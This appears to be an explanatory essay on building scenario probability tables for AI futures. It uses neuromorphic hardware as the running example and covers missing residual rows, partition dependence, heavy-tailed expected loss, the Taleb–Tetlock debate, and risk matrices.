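The table has no residual row to cover outcomes the other rows leave out. Its five rows already add up to 100 percent, so any outcome its author didn't describe gets zero probability. For example, neuromorphic chips might become standard in robots but never matter in data centers, which fits neither the niche nor the hybrid scenario.

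A second table on the wiki covers seven alternative approaches to AI. Their probabilities for 2040 add up to 25–58 percent, but the wiki's estimate for "novel paradigm dominance" by 2040 is only 15–30 percent. If each row means that one approach dominates, and only one can, the two figures should be equal. The ranges overlap between 25 and 30 percent, but a total that low requires almost every approach to be near the bottom of its own range.

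The rows could also overlap, because a new paradigm might combine several approaches. To get from 25 down to 15 percent, or from 58 down to 30, futures with a new paradigm would have to include almost two of the seven approaches on average. That is more overlap than chance alone would produce, because if the seven were independent, the probability of at least one would be at least 22 percent at the low end and 45 percent at the high end.

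The rows may also describe something weaker than dominance, such as an important contribution, or the wiki may count some of the seven as improvements to the incumbent approach. A reader can't tell which explanation is right, and so can't know whether the 2–5 percent for neuromorphic hardware in 2040 is part of the 15–30 percent.

### When a row is missing

People rarely notice what a table leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. A fault tree divides the ways a system can fail into branches, much as a scenario table divides the future into rows.

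*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same three psychologists (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the main figures. In the study, 93 college students saw a full tree with six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures to start a car belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Their instructions warned them that the categories probably didn't cover everything.

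If these groups had noticed the gap, they would have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems", but they moved only a little of it. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group with a shortened tree | People | Given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
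| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from people in the same line of work who saw the full tree. The mechanics did better than the students but still gave less than half of what was needed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely. A table with missing rows can therefore make the total risk look smaller.

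Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might fail to think of causes that aren't listed, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust whoever drew the tree. They found that failing to think of unlisted causes was a broad problem, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes added to it. A neuromorphic table is prone to both errors, since few readers can list the other new kinds of hardware and many won't know where to put a hybrid.

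The experiment doesn't give a correction factor for the residual row. The students' figures for "all other problems" were about three times too small, but the researchers had deliberately removed a large part of the tree. Someone who has left out only minor routes to transformative AI would be wrong to triple the residual row.

### When someone splits a row

Splitting a row can raise its total even though the events haven't changed. In the car study, people attributed about 30 percent more failures to a set of problems when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

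Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general explanation, which is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" means the same as "death from an accident", but the longer description brings more examples to mind and usually gets a higher probability. The theory predicts that listing the ways an event could happen raises its judged probability and that listing the alternatives lowers it, and the experiments supported both predictions. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which is another reason to ask a panel for "how many in 1,000".

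Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a related bias that they call partition dependence. They explain that people start by giving every row an equal share and then adjust too little. With five rows, people start at 20 percent each, so unlikely rows end up with too much probability and likely ones with too little.

A simple model shows how much this could change a small probability. Suppose someone believes neuromorphic hardware has a 2 percent chance, but the number they write down is a weighted average, with 90 percent of the weight on their belief and 10 percent on an equal share for each row. In a table with five rows, the equal share is 20 percent, so they write 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 percent.

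| Number of rows | What they write for neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 2.3% |

This illustration uses the same belief in every row. With five rows, a belief of only 1.1 percent would produce the wiki's 3 percent for a breakthrough.

People's estimates of how often various causes of death occur show a similar pattern, although they had no fixed total to divide. Slovic and colleagues report typical estimates of 183 deaths a year from botulism in the United States, when the real number was 2, and about 46,000 from cancer, when it was 328,000. The first number people saw also affected their estimates. Those told that 1,000 people a year died of electrocution gave lower estimates for most causes than those told that 50,000 died in motor vehicle accidents, in some cases by a factor of five. Panelists should therefore start with an empty table rather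 than one with 60 percent already in the first row.

The evidence for partition dependence is good but not uniform. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment, supported the effect overall but found that it depended on context more than the researchers had expected.

Asking for ranges instead of single probabilities doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability. They could have used a wide range to express their ignorance, but their answers still depended on how many rows they saw.

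Naming the missing possibilities works better. In the car study, adding detail to a branch made little difference, because people who saw only its name could judge how important the full branch would look. The residual row of a scenario table can therefore list "anything else, including optical chips, quantum computers and new training methods on ordinary chips" without describing each one.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* explores a remedy based on subtraction. Its model, like the one above, adds a person's real support for an event to an equal share, so subtracting one answer from another cancels the equal share. Suppose someone believes that optical chips have a 3 percent chance and neuromorphic chips 2 percent. If asked only "neuromorphic or not?", they write 6.8 percent. If asked about "optical or neuromorphic" and then about "optical",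 they write 9.5 and 7.7 percent. The difference, 1.8 percent, is much closer to the 2 percent they believe, but the method relies on the person giving the equal share the same weight both times.

None of these experiments can show whether longer or shorter descriptions produce better estimates. Unpacking a neglected residual row probably helps, but if only the neuromorphic row is unpacked, its estimate will probably be too high. A panel's organizer can measure the effect of layout by giving half the members a short table and the other half a long one. If neuromorphic hardware gets 4 percent in the short table and 2 percent in the long one, the layout accounts for a factor of two.

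The choice of rows affects plans even when nobody assigns probabilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used for national planning were about terrorism, which skewed its list of needed capabilities. They measure the share of AI scenarios in which a government capability would help, which gives every scenario equal weight. To avoid favoring the kinds of scenario they happened to think of, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Readers can then criticize the choice of features, but that choice still affects how much each kind of scenario counts.

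### A correct probability and a wrong idea of the harm

Suppose the wiki's five probabilities are exactly right. The next table adds an illustrative loss to each row, which is the harm that outcome would cause if nobody had prepared for it.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remains niche | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hybrid systems | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Energy crisis forces a paradigm shift | 10% | 50 | 5.0 |
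| Breakthrough enables transformative AI | 3% | 1,000 | 30.0 |
| Abandoned | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |

The breakthrough row has 3 percent of the probability and 79 percent of the expected loss. Even at 1 percent, its expected loss would exceed that of the other four rows combined. A planner who prepares for the most likely future would address less than 2 percent of the expected loss. Sorting the rows by expected loss would put the breakthrough first.

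The 1,000 units are also an average, and the actual loss could be far higher or lower. Researchers disagree about whether a probability is useful at all when the possible losses vary that much.

### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb is known for writing about rare events in financial markets. In 2022 he and two co-authors called research on superforecasters a "masquerade" because yes-or-no questions leave out the size of the harm.

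Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the argument in mathematical form. Let *K* be a threshold, such as 1,000 units of harm, and *P* the probability that the loss exceeds it. Every loss above *K* consists of *K* and an excess. The first part contributes *K* times *P* to the expected loss. For the excess, imagine cutting it into thin slices. We lose the slice at level *x* only if the total loss is greater than *x*, so adding up the slices gives the area under the curve of those probabilities:

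> Expected loss from outcomes beyond *K* = *K*·*P* + area under the tail above *K*

A forecaster who multiplies the probability by the loss at the threshold leaves out the second term. How much this matters depends on how quickly large losses become rare. In a Pareto tail, which statisticians often use for wars, pandemics and financial losses, the probability of exceeding *x* is *P*·(*K*/*x*)^*a*. The smaller the tail index *a*, the more probability there is for enormous losses. The area under this tail is *K*·*P*/(*a* − 1), so the whole expected loss is

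> *K*·*P*·*a*/(*a* − 1).

For a 2 percent chance of losing more than 1,000 units, *K*·*P* is 20 units.

| Tail index *a* | Multiple of *K*·*P* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 60 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 220 |

With *a* at 1.5, raising the probability from 2 to 3 percent increases the expected loss from 60 to 90 units. Leaving the probability at 2 percent and lowering *a* to 1.1 increases the expected loss to 220 units. Someone who spends months deciding between 2 and 3 percent and ignores the shape of the tail is therefore working on the smaller uncertainty.

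The probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. Suppose better safeguards prevent many moderate disasters but make the remaining ones worse, so that *P* falls from 3 to 2 percent and *a* falls from 2 to 1.1. The expected loss then rises from 60 to 220 units. A tournament that scored only the yes-or-no question would still show the risk falling.

Small errors in a probability can also become large errors in the loss. Suppose a planner asks for the loss that has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded, and the forecaster names one whose real chance is 0.1 percent. In a Pareto tail, the forecaster's figure is about twice the right answer when *a* is 3, eight times when *a* is 1.1, and a hundred times when *a* is 0.5. Taleb and colleagues add that words such as "war" don't define an event precisely enough, since a war can have 200 casualties or a million.

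If *a* is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite expected loss, and Taleb and colleagues estimate *a* to be well below 1 for pandemics and wars. But real losses have a limit, because a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive. If *a* is 0.5 and the largest possible loss is 10,000 times *K*, the expected loss is 199 times *K*·*P*. With a limit of 1,000 times *K*, it is 62 times *K*·*P*. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on the worst case the forecaster allows.

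In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that their program never tried to estimate tails. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organizers chose events that experts had judged 10 to 90 percent likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the program's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its competitors. They compare dismissing this result because it doesn't measure extreme risks to dismissing a 30 percent improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away.

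Tetlock and colleagues also separate skill at telling real threats from false ones from the decision about when to sound an alarm. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who want to catch 84 percent of real threats have to accept false alarms in 50 percent of harmless cases, while ordinary forecasters have to accept them in 67 percent. Better forecasting reduces the false alarms needed to catch the same share of threats, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. Taleb's program is about that decision, so they see it as complementary to better forecasting.

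Tetlock and colleagues' strongest argument is that precaution needs probabilities too. Preparing for every imaginable disaster would be too expensive, and a rule against all technologies with a frightening worst case would let anyone with a persuasive story block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Even Taleb's side accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, and identifying them requires at least an unspoken judgment of probability. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in fall 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent, and whether a record of the briefers' accuracy would have made action more likely. Short-term questions can also give early warning of larger dangers.

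They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how well superforecasters handle extreme risks. Finding out who is well calibrated on such events might take centuries. For extreme risks, they would ask for whole probability distributions and switch to a scoring rule such as the logarithmic one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) likewise write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for forecasting existential risk.

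Taleb and colleagues reject the idea that the two programs are complementary. They ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent would ever change a decision, and why people so skilled at forecasting aren't rich.

In the paper's formula, which is correct, the expected loss is proportional to the probability *P* as long as the threshold and the shape of the tail stay the same. Skill at predicting *P* therefore gives some information about the expected loss, although the paper concludes that it gives none. An increase in *P* from 15 to 17 percent raises the expected loss by 13 percent, which might not matter, but an increase from 1 to 10 percent raises it tenfold. The same is true even for very heavy tails if there is a limit on the largest loss. When the shape of the tail is unknown, the probability is a poor substitute for the expected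 loss, but it is still needed to calculate it. A scenario table should therefore have one column for the probability and another for the range of harm.

### Small rows and shared causes

Many tables replace small probabilities with "<5%". That label could mean 0.1 percent or 4.9 percent, which for a loss of 1,000 units gives an expected loss of 1 unit or 49 units. It also prevents readers from adding up the rows, because ten rows marked "<5%" could have a combined probability of 1 percent or almost 50 percent.

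Official cutoffs can remove a row from the table altogether. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. A 2 percent chance spread over the years to 2100 is about 1 in 3,700 per year, so the neuromorphic scenario is easily likely enough to include, but the two-year limit would still exclude it because the factories alone would take about ten years.

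Small probabilities also add up. Slovic and colleagues report that about one in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a fatal accident, which makes a seat belt seem hardly necessary. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed was about 1 percent and of a disabling injury 33 percent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favorable to seat belts. Similarly, seven unlikely routes at 3 percent each have a combined chance of 21 percent if only one can come first. A table should show that subtotal, because a planner may be able to prepare for "some new kind of hardware" more easily than for each kind separately.

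Adding up the table's rows doesn't show whether they depend on the same cause. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event disables systems meant to back each other up. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

Suppose ten disasters each have a 2 percent chance of happening, and each would cause a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 20 units however the disasters are related. But the chance that five or more happen is less than one in a million if they are independent, and 1 in 50 if one shared cause triggers all ten. A list of ten rows at 2 percent looks the same in both cases.

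Only one route to transformative AI can come first, but a shared driver can make all the unlikely routes more likely. Suppose a table gives ten such routes a 2 percent chance each of coming first. If the incumbent approach has a 20 percent chance of stalling, each route might have an 8 percent chance after a stall and 0.5 percent otherwise. Together they would then have an 80 percent chance after a stall and 5 percent otherwise, but the table would show only the average of 20 percent.

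### Risk matrices

Many organizations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The color of each cell gives the priority, often from green for low to red for very high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, points out that little research has tested whether these grids improve decisions. Typical ones can correctly compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks end up in the same cell. A cell that covers probabilities of 1 to 5 percent and any loss above 1,000 units could hold one scenario with an expected loss of 10 units and another with an expected loss of 500.

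A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order when severe events are rarer than mild ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's argument with a four-cell grid that rates likelihood and severity as low or high. Two low ratings make a low risk, one low and one high make a medium risk, and two high ratings make a high risk.

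For example, suppose a hazard's frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, count as "high" from 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. The grid rates a hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 as medium because its frequency is high, but its expected harm (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. The grid rates a hazard with a severity of 0.35 and a frequency of 0.4 as low because neither is high, but its expected harm is 0.14, more than twice as much. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected harm than every hazard rated low.

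Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on twelve infections transmitted by blood transfusion in Canada. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Risks in the matrix's low-risk category differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix didn't put any of the real infections in the wrong order, and the team found a reversal only after adding invented cases that fit the pattern in the data. They concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions without determining them.

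Scenarios about AI are more exposed to this problem than the blood data, because the most severe ones are often the least likely and the top severity category usually has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues model AI-assisted cyberattacks without the grid, simulating many combinations of their estimates to get a distribution of yearly damage. They link the inputs to AI systems' scores on tests of hacking ability, so the result changes as the systems improve. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but readers can see which input they disagree with.

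### The repaired table

The first repair is to make every row a possible answer to the same question: what does the first transformative AI system run on? The next table assumes, like the running scenario, that transformative AI arrives before 2100, and all its numbers are illustrative. Harm means the extra harm if nobody has prepared for that route, and the range excludes the lowest and highest tenth of cases.

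| What the first transformative system depends on | Probability | Probability if the incumbent stalls | Range of harm | Average harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent approach for most of its training and operation | 88% | 57.2% | 1–10 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Neuromorphic hardware for most of both | 2% | 8.8% | 20–2,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Neuromorphic hardware for most of one but not the other | 3% | 9% | 10–450 | 200 | 6 |
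| Another new kind of hardware for most of both | 2% | 8% | 20–2,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Residual: anything else, including new training methods on ordinary chips and routes nobody has named | 5% | 17% | 20–2,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | | | **100.4** |

The residual row has 5 percent of the probability but about half of the expected harm. Its range is copied from the neuromorphic row for lack of a better guess, so it is mainly a reason for a planner to favor precautions that would work for many routes. The third column shows how the rows' probabilities change together. The four routes other than the incumbent have a combined probability of 12 percent, which rises to 43 percent if the incumbent stalls and falls to about 4 percent if it doesn't.

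The average harm for neuromorphic hardware is five times the typical harm. If the harm follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, half of the cases are below 200 units and the worst tenth account for about 70 percent of the average. About 14 of the row's 20 units of expected harm then come from outcomes with a combined probability of 0.2 percent.

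The range itself may be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, 20 to 50 percent of the true values fall outside. In another study, seven internationally known engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would fail, giving ranges that should each have had a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. Widening the range for neuromorphic hardware from 20–2,000 to 10–4,000 units, with the typical case still at 200, would raise the average harm from 1,000 to about 3,100 units and the row's expected harm from 20 to 61 units.

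A table row has no room for reasons, so the neuromorphic row needs a separate entry to explain it. The numbers in that entry are also illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The first transformative AI system depends on neuromorphic hardware for most of its training and operation |
| Deadline | Transformative AI arrives before 2100; otherwise the forecast is void |
| Probability | 2%, or 1.6% without the condition if transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving in time |
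| Meaning of the range | 1–4%, the results under slightly different but reasonable assumptions |
| Range of harm | 20–2,000 units in the middle 80% of cases; typical case 200, average 1,000 |
| Driver: the incumbent stalls (20% chance) | 8.8% with a stall, 0.3% without |
| Driver: electricity shortage (30% chance) | 3% with a shortage, 1.6% without; a shortage can cause a stall, so readers shouldn't apply both changes in full |
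| Trigger: competitive spiking model trained from scratch by the end of 2030 | 17% if it occurs, 0.9% if it doesn't |
| Trigger: no transformative AI by any route by the end of 2031 | About 4% |
| Last revised | December 5, 2026 |
| Next scheduled check | December 31, 2028 |
| Residual row | 5% for routes outside the named rows |
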